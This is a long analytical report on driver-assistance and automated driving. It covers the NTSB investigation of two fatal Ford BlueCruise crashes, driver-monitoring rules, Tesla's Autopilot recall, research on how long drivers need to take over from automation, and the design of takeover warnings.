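The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. The motorway was straight and lit, and a driver ahead of him had already changed lanes to avoid the Honda. When his car gave its last alert, the Honda was about 270 metres away. He evidently looked up, since the alert had ended by the time the detailed recording began three seconds later. He then looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1 and the road for 0.2. Each look at the road reset Ford's timer but was too short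 for him to recognise that the Honda was not moving.

The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That exceeds Euro NCAP's ten-second limit, so a system with that rule would probably have given another alert. We can't be certain, because parts of the 30 seconds are missing from the record and a two-second look at the road would have reset the count. The driver later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. He may have believed this, since he kept glancing up.

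In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver facing forwards with her eyes open, but it also photographed a dark, rectangular object in her left hand near the top of the steering wheel. To test whether the system could have missed a phone, investigators put another driver in the same position in a matching car and asked him to look at one. Each time, the system recorded him as looking at the windscreen. The camera estimates the direction of a driver's gaze but not its distance, and it had no view of the space between the wheel and the windscreen, so the software could not distinguish looking at a phone held there from looking at the road beyond it.

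The woman was probably using her phone, but this is not proven, because investigators never gained access to it and her records show no call or text at the time of the crash. She had also been drinking, and the NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired. Another car that had just swerved around the stopped vehicles may have blocked her view of them for a while, but its sudden manoeuvre would also have warned an attentive driver. At the speed limit, she could have had a clear view for nearly eight seconds.

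### Why neither car braked

Ford designed its adaptive cruise control so that above 65 mph (105 km/h) it does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at long range, and Ford was concerned about unnecessary sudden braking, much as Uber had been before the crash in Tempe. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a system for avoiding crashes but does not mention this restriction.

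Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on in both cars. In Philadelphia, the car's combined camera and radar data did not show the stopped Hyundai until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 15 metres away. The software gave this detection a confidence of 0, and braking requires 5. The San Antonio car did not save the equivalent data, so it is unclear whether its sensors detected the Honda. Ford told the NTSB it would not expect current systems of this type to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at such speeds at night.

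When BlueCruise was in use on a fast road at night, the driver was therefore the main protection against hitting a stopped car. Stopped cars in a live lane are rare, so drivers had little reason to expect one and almost no practice at reacting. Ford had left them the kind of task that Bainbridge warned about, and the manual did not explain how much depended on them.

### Findings, recommendations and Ford's reply

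The NTSB determined that the probable cause of each crash was the driver's failure to respond because overreliance on the system had left them distracted. In Philadelphia, it also cited alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis. But it listed Ford's technology as a contributing factor in both crashes. In San Antonio, the car could not detect and respond to the Honda. In Philadelphia, Ford had not properly integrated BlueCruise with the car's speed-limit assistance, which drivers could leave off or set to allow 20 mph (32 km/h) above the limit. Drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise.

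The board made six new recommendations. It asked Ford to:

- detect repeated short distractions, and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it
- give alerts at intervals that keep drivers' eyes off the road for as little time as possible
- keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and set stricter speed margins that take account of traffic and the complexity of the road

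The NTSB asked NHTSA to require similar driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, along with better crash data recording and automatic crash reports to the manufacturer. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 design, including maximum speeds. The board cannot impose rules. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said that regulators "cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology" (NTSB (2026)).

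The request for automatic reports matters for every safety claim based on the number of known crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called. If a company can take weeks to learn of two fatal crashes, it probably never hears of many minor ones.

Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", that alcohol was a key factor, and that it would seriously consider the recommendations, according to ArcaMax. The first point is fair but limited, because the board criticised the design of BlueCruise rather than a broken part. The point about alcohol applies mainly to the Philadelphia crash. In San Antonio, police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated, though the driver of the stationary Honda had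 a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit, which may be why he had stopped there.

According to CBT News, the board also concluded that an updated version of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes. NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending at the time.

### Ford's research before the launch

Ford studied how drivers misunderstand hands-free driving systems before it introduced BlueCruise in 2021. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* draws on unredacted company documents from 2018 and 2019. In the first study, more than 40 people drove a Cadillac with General Motors' Super Cruise on a motorway in Michigan. One in four wrongly believed the car would steer itself back if it left its lane, and 80 per cent missed the first flashing light signalling them to take the wheel, though they noticed later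 warnings. Drivers also worried about becoming complacent.

In 2019, on a Californian motorway, Ford tested a system it was developing. More than half of the drivers failed to press the correct button for adaptive cruise control, and 60 per cent held the same mistaken belief about leaving the lane. When Ford simulated an event that required the drivers to take over, 10 per cent did not respond to the first prompts.

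Ford told The Wall Street Journal that it had since improved the graphics and alerts, and that nearly all test drivers understood the critical features after a single drive. General Motors said that the 2018 results don't reflect its current system or customers' familiarity with the technology. Both companies may be right about the confusion that these studies measured, because people learn which button to press. But experience may make complacency worse. A tutorial would probably not have helped the San Antonio driver, who had owned his car from new, had driven it for over 19,000 kilometres and understood how BlueCruise worked.

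Ford also says that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. That condition assumes away the main problem.

### Tesla's 2023 recall and what followed

By then, NHTSA had tried to correct the same problem in a much larger fleet. It spent more than two years investigating Tesla's Autopilot and reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but sent the cars a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks on drivers who used the steering function, and suspended the function for those who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention.

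In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this remedy was adequate, after crashes in cars that had received it. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The crashes do not prove that the remedy failed, because many would still occur even if it had halved their number. Judging the remedy would require a fair comparison of crash rates before and after the update, and some measure of how often drivers looked away.

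The October 2026 crash in Fairfield involving a patrol car has drawn attention to the same question, but it is too early to use it as evidence about the remedy. Investigators would first have to confirm whether a driver-assistance system was engaged, which software the car had, what alerts it gave and what the driver was doing.

Concern about supervision also extends beyond carmakers. In September 2026, comma.ai came under investigation. The company sells a device that adds assisted steering and speed control to existing cars and monitors the driver with its own camera. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect, but it is difficult in practice for the company to ensure adequate supervision in many car models it did not design.

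### Whether stricter monitoring changes behaviour

Alerts get people to look up or touch the wheel. The San Antonio driver looked at the road after his alert, and reminders kept drivers' eyes forward in the test-track study. Whether alerts restore attention for long is much less certain. In a recent study that NTSB cites, drivers of a car that required hands on the wheel received a first warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles (5 km) on average. The frequency of these warnings suggests that they did not teach drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

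The number of warnings can also be a misleading measure of attention. If a car gives fewer warnings after a month, its driver may be watching the road more closely, or may have learned how long the car waits before giving one. Researchers can distinguish the two only by measuring something that doesn't affect when the car gives a warning, such as how quickly drivers notice an unexpected hazard.

Euro NCAP's stricter rules are still a sensible improvement. With a three-second limit, the San Antonio driver would have received his last alert at least two seconds earlier, when the Honda was already in view and more than 330 metres away. Adding up short glances would target the pattern he then fell into. Neither rule addresses the problem found in the test-track study. The EU has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, so researchers should eventually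 be able to compare crash rates in large numbers of cars with and without them.

Another approach is to give the driver more to do. The NTSB cites research on systems that share the steering, letting the driver correct the car's position with light pressure on the wheel. These systems hold the centre of the lane less precisely, and drivers stay more engaged, partly because they can feel that the car is imperfect. This benefit depends on the driver's hands being on the wheel, so carmakers that sell hands-free driving have to rely more on the camera.

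## How long a person needs to take over

The driver of a Level 2 car should already be watching the road when something goes wrong, but a Level 3 driver may be halfway through an email and has to put it aside, look up and work out what is happening. Researchers have timed how long drivers need to take over in well over a hundred experiments. The average is under three seconds, but some drivers take several times as long. Researchers usually stop timing when the driver first brakes or steers, and the driver may not yet understand the scene by then.

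### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading on a tablet when the alarm sounds. She has to hear it and recognise it as a request to drive. She looks up, puts the tablet down and moves her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals. Meanwhile she works out which lane the car is in, what lies ahead and whether anyone is alongside. Then she chooses between braking and steering, and acts. These steps overlap, and a driver in a hurry can shorten some of them.

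In an early experiment, reported in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator. The car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while the participants did a visual task on a screen. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and would alert them if they needed to take over. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside, revealing a crash in their lane, and the alarm sounded. Half of the participants then had five seconds before reaching the crash, and the others had seven.

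The table gives the average times. The first two rows come from measurements Gold and Bengler published in 2014 for the same two time budgets.

| Time after the alarm | Five-second budget | Seven-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| First deliberate braking | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |

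Drivers given two more seconds to take over put their hands on the wheel only 0.3 seconds later, but waited more than a second longer before steering. The physical steps took about the same time in both groups, and drivers spent most of the extra time looking and deciding.

Only a minority of drivers, even in the slower group, looked over their shoulder before changing lane, although they had just been looking at a screen and could not have known what was in their blind spot. The researchers had left the middle lane empty, and they concluded that both groups could have had accidents if a car had been in the blind spot. Three drivers in the five-second group were so overwhelmed that they unnecessarily stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

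*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) describes an experiment in which some drivers had taken over by the usual measure, since they pressed the brake, but could do nothing more to prevent a collision. Schwarz, in a paper for the Enhanced Safety of Vehicles conference, cites data suggesting that drivers may need around 15 seconds to regain control after a high level of automation and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car completely. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds.

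### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Average takeover times in the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of the range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In one of the fastest conditions, drivers only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, which took them 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, drivers had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it.

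The researchers analysed the data in three ways. They first compared pairs of conditions from the same study, such as driving with and without a device in the hand. Since little else changes within a pair, we can attribute the difference to that factor, but each comparison used no more than 17 studies. They then looked for correlations across all 520 averages, which uses far more data, but studies that differ in one respect tend to differ in others too. Finally, they fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates each factor's effect with the others held constant and allows for some studies producing slower times overall.

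The model's baseline estimate is 2.15 seconds for an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request, a hands-free visual task and no other traffic to consider. The table shows how much various changes add to or subtract from that time.

| Change | Pairs within studies | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time instead of little | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
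| Visual task, hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other vehicles to take into account | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Audible request instead of a silent one | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Not included |

The paired results for traffic and audible requests are the weakest, because each rests on five or fewer studies. In the model the effects multiply. Holding a device makes a takeover 26 per cent longer, and having to watch for other vehicles makes it 20 per cent longer, so a driver in both situations needs

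$$2.15 \times 1.26 \times 1.20 \approx 3.25 \text{ seconds}$$

A handheld device slows a takeover because the driver must first put it down. In separate experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to move their arms from the task back to the controls than to perceive and understand the takeover request. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices at all if a takeover might be urgent. UNECE's rule on suspending entertainment covers only the car's own screens, so it does not apply to handheld devices.

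Listening and purely mental tasks had no clear effect on takeover time, but a driver lost in thought may brake promptly and still misjudge the traffic.

Drivers took over about a second faster the second time they were asked, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people repeatedly. An owner whose car has not made an urgent request for six months is more like a participant on the first trial, so the published averages are probably too short for that owner.

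Age had no consistent effect, even though some of the paired studies compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may also drive more cautiously and become less absorbed in other tasks. Liang and colleagues compared two experiments whose results were similarly mixed. In one, older drivers who had been reading needed 4.33 seconds to take over, while younger ones needed 3.61. The other found no significant difference between the age groups. Neither experiment provides much evidence about drivers over 80, whom researchers have rarely tested.

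### Why a slower takeover can be a better one

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found that the most common time budgets were 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, with average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively. Drivers given seven seconds are no less capable than those given three, so Zhang and colleagues distinguish how fast people can take over from how fast they want to. When nothing is urgent, it is sensible for a driver to check the mirrors and adjust the seat first.

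Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take over without pressure in ordinary situations, similar to approaching a motorway exit. The drivers either watched the system or read a newspaper. Their takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who had been reading were slower on average and varied more. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that drivers without time pressure take a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure, depending on what they were doing.

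Takeover time alone doesn't show whether a driver did the right thing, so researchers also measure quality. One measure is the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if nothing changed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

A driver 40 metres behind a stopped lorry and approaching at 20 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Researchers record the lowest value during the manoeuvre, which shows how close the driver came to crashing.

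They also record peak acceleration. Braking and swerving both use the tyres' grip, so Gold and colleagues combined the two:

$$a = \sqrt{a_{\text{long}}^2 + a_{\text{lat}}^2}$$

Here $a_{\text{long}}$ is the acceleration along the road and $a_{\text{lat}}$ is the acceleration sideways. On a dry road, a car starts to slide at roughly 9 or 10 m/s². Lane deviation, which is how far the car strays from its line, shows whether the driver is steering steadily again.

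Crashes are the most important outcome, but an experiment with a few dozen people produces few of them. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator papers. All of them gave takeover times, but only nine reported time to collision and eight the crash rate, so researchers know much more about how quickly people take over than about how well they do it.

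In Gold and colleagues' experiment, drivers taking over from the automated system had an average peak acceleration of 6.8 m/s² with the five-second budget and 5.7 m/s² with seven seconds. The groups were small, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Even with the two extra seconds, there was a much clearer gap between these drivers, who had looked away from the road, and a comparison group who had been driving manually. The manual drivers averaged only 2.9 and 1.8 m/s² in the same two situations. They were already watching the road and could move over gently.

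The extra time still helped in one respect. The seven-second group began to brake a second later but had more road left when they did:

| | Five-second budget | Seven-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Braking begins | 2.06 s after the alarm | 3.10 s after the alarm |
| Distance left at 120 km/h | 98 m | 130 m |
| Braking needed to stop in time | 5.7 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² |

Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis analysed 51 studies and also found that shorter takeover times went together with higher peak accelerations, less steady lane keeping and somewhat more crashes, according to a summary by NRSO, a road-safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens. An emergency can cause both the quick reaction and the crash, so this finding does not mean that drivers should hesitate. Within any one emergency, a delay only leaves less road in which to respond. A driver in the seven-second group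 who waited another second would have lost 33 metres.

An earlier takeover request helps, up to a point. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve once the time budget exceeds what the driver needs and get worse again when it is much too long. The improvement has good support, but the later decline is less certain because some of the studies they cite found only that the benefit levels off. They propose that the car predict how long the particular driver will need, given the task and the traffic, and set the time budget accordingly. The car could do this easily for a planned exit, but if its sensors detect an obstacle late, it cannot give the driver more time.

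### Where the reviews disagree

Sekadakis and Yannis estimated the percentage by which each factor changes takeover time, and some of their results contradict those of Zhang and colleagues. They found that urgent requests made takeovers 36.7 per cent longer, whereas high urgency makes them 37 per cent shorter in Zhang and colleagues' model. Each step up in traffic volume shortened takeovers by 10.8 per cent in Sekadakis and Yannis's results, perhaps because busy roads keep drivers alert, but Zhang and colleagues found that surrounding traffic lengthened them.

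The reviews may be measuring different things. Zhang and colleagues defined urgency mainly by the time left before a collision. Sekadakis and Yannis estimated the effect of the time budget separately, at 1.8 per cent per extra second, so their figure for urgency must reflect something other than a short budget. Zhang and colleagues assessed traffic by whether the driver had to account for other vehicles when choosing a manoeuvre, which is different from how full the road is.

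Zhang and colleagues have the stronger case on urgency, because their model, their comparisons within single studies and Gold and colleagues' experiment all agree. One of the experiments in Liang and colleagues' review also supports Zhang and colleagues on traffic. In that experiment, younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium and 3.52 in heavy.

Estimates of how much a takeover request shortens response time also differ widely. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded 0.58 seconds faster with a request than without one. Sekadakis and Yannis estimated a reduction of 64.7 per cent, which would cut a takeover time of 2.7 seconds to about one second. Both found that drivers take longer to respond when the system fails without a warning, but neither figure is reliable enough to calculate how much longer.

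Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple experiments on basic simulators, while Zhang and colleagues found that simulator quality made no significant difference. These findings probably conflict less than they seem to, because Soares and colleagues grouped experiments by their overall pattern, and the ones on basic simulators also tended to have easy situations and no distracting task. Any of these three features could explain the shorter times.

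### Why an average cannot set a safety limit

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests in which two real cars asked the driver to take over about half a second before they began to leave their lane. The paper compares this with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, which it describes as generally considered the minimum a driver needs. Half a second is far too short, but because 2.72 seconds is an average, it would also be too short for a large share of drivers.

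The distribution of takeover times has a long tail on the slow side. Nobody can respond in less than zero seconds, but a few people take very long. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Given a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, its two parameters are

$$\sigma^2 = \ln\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{m^2}\right), \qquad \mu = \ln m - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

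and the share of drivers who have not yet responded at time $t$ is

$$P(T > t) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

Liang and colleagues list a group of young drivers who had been reading and were in no hurry. Their mean takeover time was 3.61 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds, which gives $\sigma \approx 0.469$ and $\mu \approx 1.174$. The second group in the table was young drivers on a phone call who faced an urgent situation in heavy traffic.

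| | Reading, not urgent | Phone call, urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.61 s | 3.66 s |
| Standard deviation | 1.79 s | 1.24 s |
| Not back in control after 4 s | 33% | 33% |
| After 7 s | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| After 10 s | 0.8% | 0.07% |

The groups' average takeover times differ by a twentieth of a second, and a third of each group is still not driving after four seconds. But after ten seconds, the share still not driving is about twelve times as high among the readers. An engineer who knew only the averages would have treated the groups as the same. Part of the difference may come from the design of the urgent experiment, which gave drivers at most eight seconds before a collision, so none of them could have taken ten seconds to respond.

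The estimated share of slow responses also depends on the curve. A symmetrical bell curve with the readers' mean and standard deviation would put one driver in 5,600 beyond ten seconds, whereas the lognormal puts one in 125 there. The lognormal figure is close to the one in 100 assumed in the earlier risk example for Level 3. These drivers would still not have responded when UNECE's ten-second rule lets the car begin to stop by itself, but most would probably respond a little later, while the car was braking.

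Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average takeover time and its standard deviation. Anything that slows the typical driver therefore tends to slow the slowest drivers much more. For the drivers who were reading, the time within which 99 per cent respond is 9.6 seconds, or 2.7 times the average. If the spread keeps growing in proportion to the average, each second added to the average adds 2.7 seconds to that time.

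The overall average of 2.72 seconds has a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. This standard deviation describes how much the averages of different conditions vary, and does not directly measure how much individual drivers vary within a condition.

The experiments are also too small to measure the extreme tail. Many had about 20 participants, and a study of that size has only about an 18 per cent chance of including anyone from the slowest 1 per cent. The averages usually left out people who never responded, which makes takeovers look faster than they were. Zhang and colleagues note that a crash may come from one takeover in 100,000, for example when the driver is asleep, and say that their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget. Other reviews do give figures. According to one, less than seven seconds is insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, ten seconds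 seems adequate. The lognormal example suggests that ten seconds is enough for a first response from nearly all drivers who are awake, provided that the car can stop safely for the rest.

### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In a simulator nobody can get hurt, so people may feel less need to hurry, which would make simulator times too long. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) acknowledges that participants also know they are in an experiment. They are probably expecting something to happen, which would make the times too short.

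*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared takeovers in a simulator with takeovers on the road. In the simulator, 26 people took over from an automated car. Another 12 people took over from Autopilot in a Tesla Model S on the M40 and M42 motorways in England. An interface repeatedly prompted the drivers to resume control in non-emergency conditions. The researchers had told them before the drive to do so only when they felt it was safe.

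| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

People on the road took over about 1.5 seconds faster than those in the simulator, but other differences between the groups may explain this. The motorway drivers had taken extra training for insurance purposes and had to supervise the Tesla throughout, with a safety driver beside them. They could take over by braking or steering, while those in the simulator had to press a button on a central screen. Both groups received a takeover request every 30 to 45 seconds, which gave them far more practice than owners get.

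The researchers concluded that simulators have good relative validity, meaning that they show the direction and relative size of effects correctly even if the absolute times are wrong. Part of their evidence was a strong correlation between the two sets of times. However, they had sorted both sets from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and two sorted lists with similar shapes nearly always correlate strongly. The result shows that the long tail exists on real roads too, but not that something which slows people by a second in a simulator will also do so on a motorway.

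Records from carmakers' own road tests give much shorter times. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which they take as a sign that real cars and simulators can give quite different results. But Google's figure of 0.84 seconds, cited by Eriksson and colleagues, came from professional test drivers who were watching for failures. If the other manufacturers' drivers were similar, the gap has more to do with attention and training than with simulators, and a Level 3 owner who has been reading is unlikely to take over as quickly.

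The study closest to ordinary Level 3 use is *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues, 2023). In it, 20 people travelled a fixed route in the San Francisco Bay Area in rush-hour traffic. A person simulated the automation, and while it was on, the participants could do what they liked. They took over faster as they gained experience, and their driving afterwards was almost unaffected. This is encouraging for traffic-jam systems like those that Mercedes and BMW sold. But several of the researchers worked for Volvo Cars. The takeovers were also not urgent and the traffic was congested, so the results are weak evidence of how people would handle an unexpected obstacle at 130 km/h.

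In a test-track study of supervised driving by Victor and colleagues, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. A study that averages the takeover times of only those who reacted would leave such drivers out.

### Long drives and sleep

Gold and colleagues' participants had been in automated mode for about 14 minutes when the alarm sounded, and the motorway drives in the Tesla lasted about 20 minutes. A driver using a Level 3 system on a holiday journey might go two hours without touching the wheel. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse the effects of long automated drives or drowsiness because too few papers recorded either.

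Drivers who had their eyes closed before the request took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert drivers with no other task, though only a handful of studies tested this. Closing your eyes because an experimenter asks you to is much easier to reverse than sleep. A person who has just woken may be groggy for some time, which researchers call sleep inertia, and can press a pedal well before they can think clearly.

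UNECE's Level 3 rules require the driver to stay awake. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) describes a simulator experiment on a system that let participants sleep in a seat that reclined to 45 degrees. Before a takeover, the seat moved upright and a voice said that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds and then continuously, and the car stopped if the participant didn't take over.

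At 130 km/h, a car travels almost 1.1 kilometres in 30 seconds. It can warn the driver that far ahead of a motorway exit on its map, but its sensors will rarely detect an obstacle at that distance. A car that lets its driver sleep therefore has to deal with most obstacles by itself.

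## Which warnings and handover designs work

Good design can help a driver with each step of a takeover. A car can vary the warning signal, its timing and the information it gives, and can return steering control gradually instead of all at once.

### Sound, light and vibration

A driver reading a phone may not see a light on the dashboard. Sound reaches someone who is looking away, but loud music can drown it out, and deaf drivers cannot rely on it. A vibrating seat avoids these problems as long as the driver can feel it. If the car uses several types of warning together, the driver is more likely to notice at least one.

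*Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibration cues in automated cars, reviews two experiments that compared sound, light and vibration, alone and in combination. Yun and Yang (2020) found that drivers performed best with all three together and worst with light alone. Politis and colleagues (2015) found that drivers took over faster after urgent requests that combined several types of signal, and less well after a visual warning alone.

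Chu, Lo and Huang (2026), in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, tested whether combining warning channels still helps without sound. Forty people sat in a simulator while the car drove itself at 97 km/h towards roadworks that blocked its lane. The takeover request was an icon on a screen, a vibration in the seat, or both.

| Signal | First steering or braking | Start of the evasive steering |
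|---|---|---|
| Icon | 1.61 s | 2.50 s |
| Vibration | 1.65 s | 2.55 s |
| Both | 1.38 s | 2.13 s |

With both signals, drivers began to steer around the roadworks about 0.4 seconds sooner, which is roughly 11 metres at that speed. Light alone was no worse than vibration alone, unlike in the earlier experiments. The participants' other task was also on a screen, so they may have seen an icon more easily than someone looking down at a phone would.

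Half of the participants wore earplugs under headphones that played white noise. Their results did not differ significantly from the others', but with 20 people in each group the researchers could have missed a small difference. People who have been deaf for years may also watch the road differently from someone wearing earplugs for an hour. Some participants had trouble feeling the vibration and others found it strong, so a car would probably need to adjust its strength for each driver.

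### Early notice and staged alarms

UNECE requires the alarm to escalate if the driver doesn't respond. A car can also give a mild notice before the takeover request. In a 2017 experiment by van der Heiden and colleagues, cited by Tabrez and colleagues, some drivers heard a series of beeps that began several seconds before the car handed over control. They stopped their other task earlier and looked at the road more than drivers who got a brief alert immediately before the transfer. An early notice should be particularly useful to someone holding a tablet, who can put it down before the situation becomes urgent.

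The beeps warned of a transfer that was certain to happen. A car can give the same kind of warning before a motorway exit, but when its software's confidence is falling, it can only warn that a handover might follow. A monitor sensitive enough to catch most failures would also give many of these warnings falsely.

Engineers could set two alarm levels, a sensitive one for a quiet notice and a stricter one for a loud request to take over. A false notice would then prompt a glance rather than an unnecessary takeover. But drivers might learn to ignore the notice, and the experiment with the beeps cannot show whether they would.

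The best timing may also depend on where the request appears. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) describes two simulator studies. The first compared requests on a lower screen with requests on a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road. The second varied the time budget. The paper recommends adapting the display location and the time budget to the hazard and the complexity of the scene.

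### False requests

After several false requests, a driver has good reason to check the road before acting, which delays the takeover. Chu and colleagues note that some drivers also switch off alarms that annoy them.

*Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) describes an experiment on how such errors affect trust. Each participant's drive included eight events, such as a deer, a cyclist or a construction zone. One group received eight valid requests. For another group, the second, third, fifth and sixth requests were false, and for a third, the car missed those four events. The researchers chose this design because earlier studies had found that false alarms and misses reduce trust in automation.

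Drivers who distrust the system may respond more slowly to a takeover request, but they may also look at the road more often and notice a hazard without being warned, so reduced trust does not necessarily make takeovers worse. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers need to measure response times and crashes after a series of false requests.

This design also could not establish what rate of false requests drivers tolerate, because it compared only two rates, none and half. Even half is low compared with the earlier example of a monitor on an ordinary road, where more than 99 alarms in 100 were false. Eight events in one session are also weak evidence of how an owner would respond to a false request every few days for a year. Chu and colleagues, whose requests were all valid, call for longer experiments with unreliable signals. For now, manufacturers have no well-founded limit to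 design for, so they should track whether their own customers respond more slowly after false requests.

### What the request tells the driver

If a car only sounds an alarm, the driver has to find the problem. In 2020, Tabrez and colleagues proposed that the car name the likely failure, and they planned an experiment to compare ways of saying it. The car would give a general alarm, name the object, give its direction, give both in a few words, or give both in a full sentence. They expected the short combination to prevent the most crashes, because a full sentence takes longer and adds little information. If "cyclist, right" takes one second to say and a full sentence takes three, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres further before the sentence ends.

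Chu and colleagues studied a similar question using icons and vibrations instead of speech. Their bare alarm was a red circle, a vibration across the middle of the seat, or both. Their instruction was a green arrow towards the safer lane, with a matching vibration pattern. Their third kind of request alerted drivers to a danger they might not have seen, using a picture of a car approaching from behind on the left or right and a vibration that moved along that side of the seat.

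The added information slowed drivers' reactions at first. They reacted after 1.45 seconds on average to the bare alarm, 1.61 to the instruction and 1.58 to the information about the other car. The car travelled about four metres further during the delay. By the time drivers began to steer around the roadworks, the timing no longer differed significantly overall between the three warnings.

Participants then manoeuvred more gently when they had more information, at least when the icon and the vibration came together. Peak acceleration averaged 9.1 m/s² after the bare alarm, close to the limit of a tyre's grip on a dry road, 8.1 after the instruction and 7.6 after the information about the other car. All three averages are high, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to brake first to switch off the automation. Still, it seems worth giving up four metres to make a skid less likely,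 unless the obstacle is very close.

Information can also be hard to decode. When the instruction came only as a vibration, drivers took 2.94 seconds to begin steering, the slowest result in the experiment. Drivers also made harder manoeuvres when the location cue came as a vibration alone than when it came with the picture. The vibration patterns were new to the participants. An owner might learn them in time, but might also forget them if requests are rare.

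Two earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether to give drivers instructions or information about their surroundings. Chu and colleagues report that one, with 24 participants, found slightly faster responses to instructions, and the other, with 21, found slightly faster processing of information. Both differences were only marginally significant. A better reason to prefer information is that a driver who is told something is on the right can check. An instruction to move left is safe only if the car has correctly judged that the left lane is free, and the car may be handing over precisely because its world model has become unreliable.

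A car could also tailor the cue to what the driver has missed. *Assessing Drivers' Situation Awareness in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Suchan and Osterloh, 2023) describes a system that uses an eye tracker to estimate which vehicles and signs the driver has looked at. It models what the driver remembers and expects, compares this with the car's sensor data, and directs the driver's attention to the most important difference. For example, if the driver has seen the lorry ahead but not the motorcycle alongside, the system points out the motorcycle.

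The system treats the car's sensor data as the truth, so it cannot point out something the car has missed. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (2025) proposes directing drivers' attention to hazards for which the software has no label. The car would estimate which part of the scene matters most, check where the driver is looking, and use sound and a head-up display to redirect their gaze. The car would still need to detect that something in that area deserves attention, and the proposal is still only a concept.

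### Displays for errors the car does not detect

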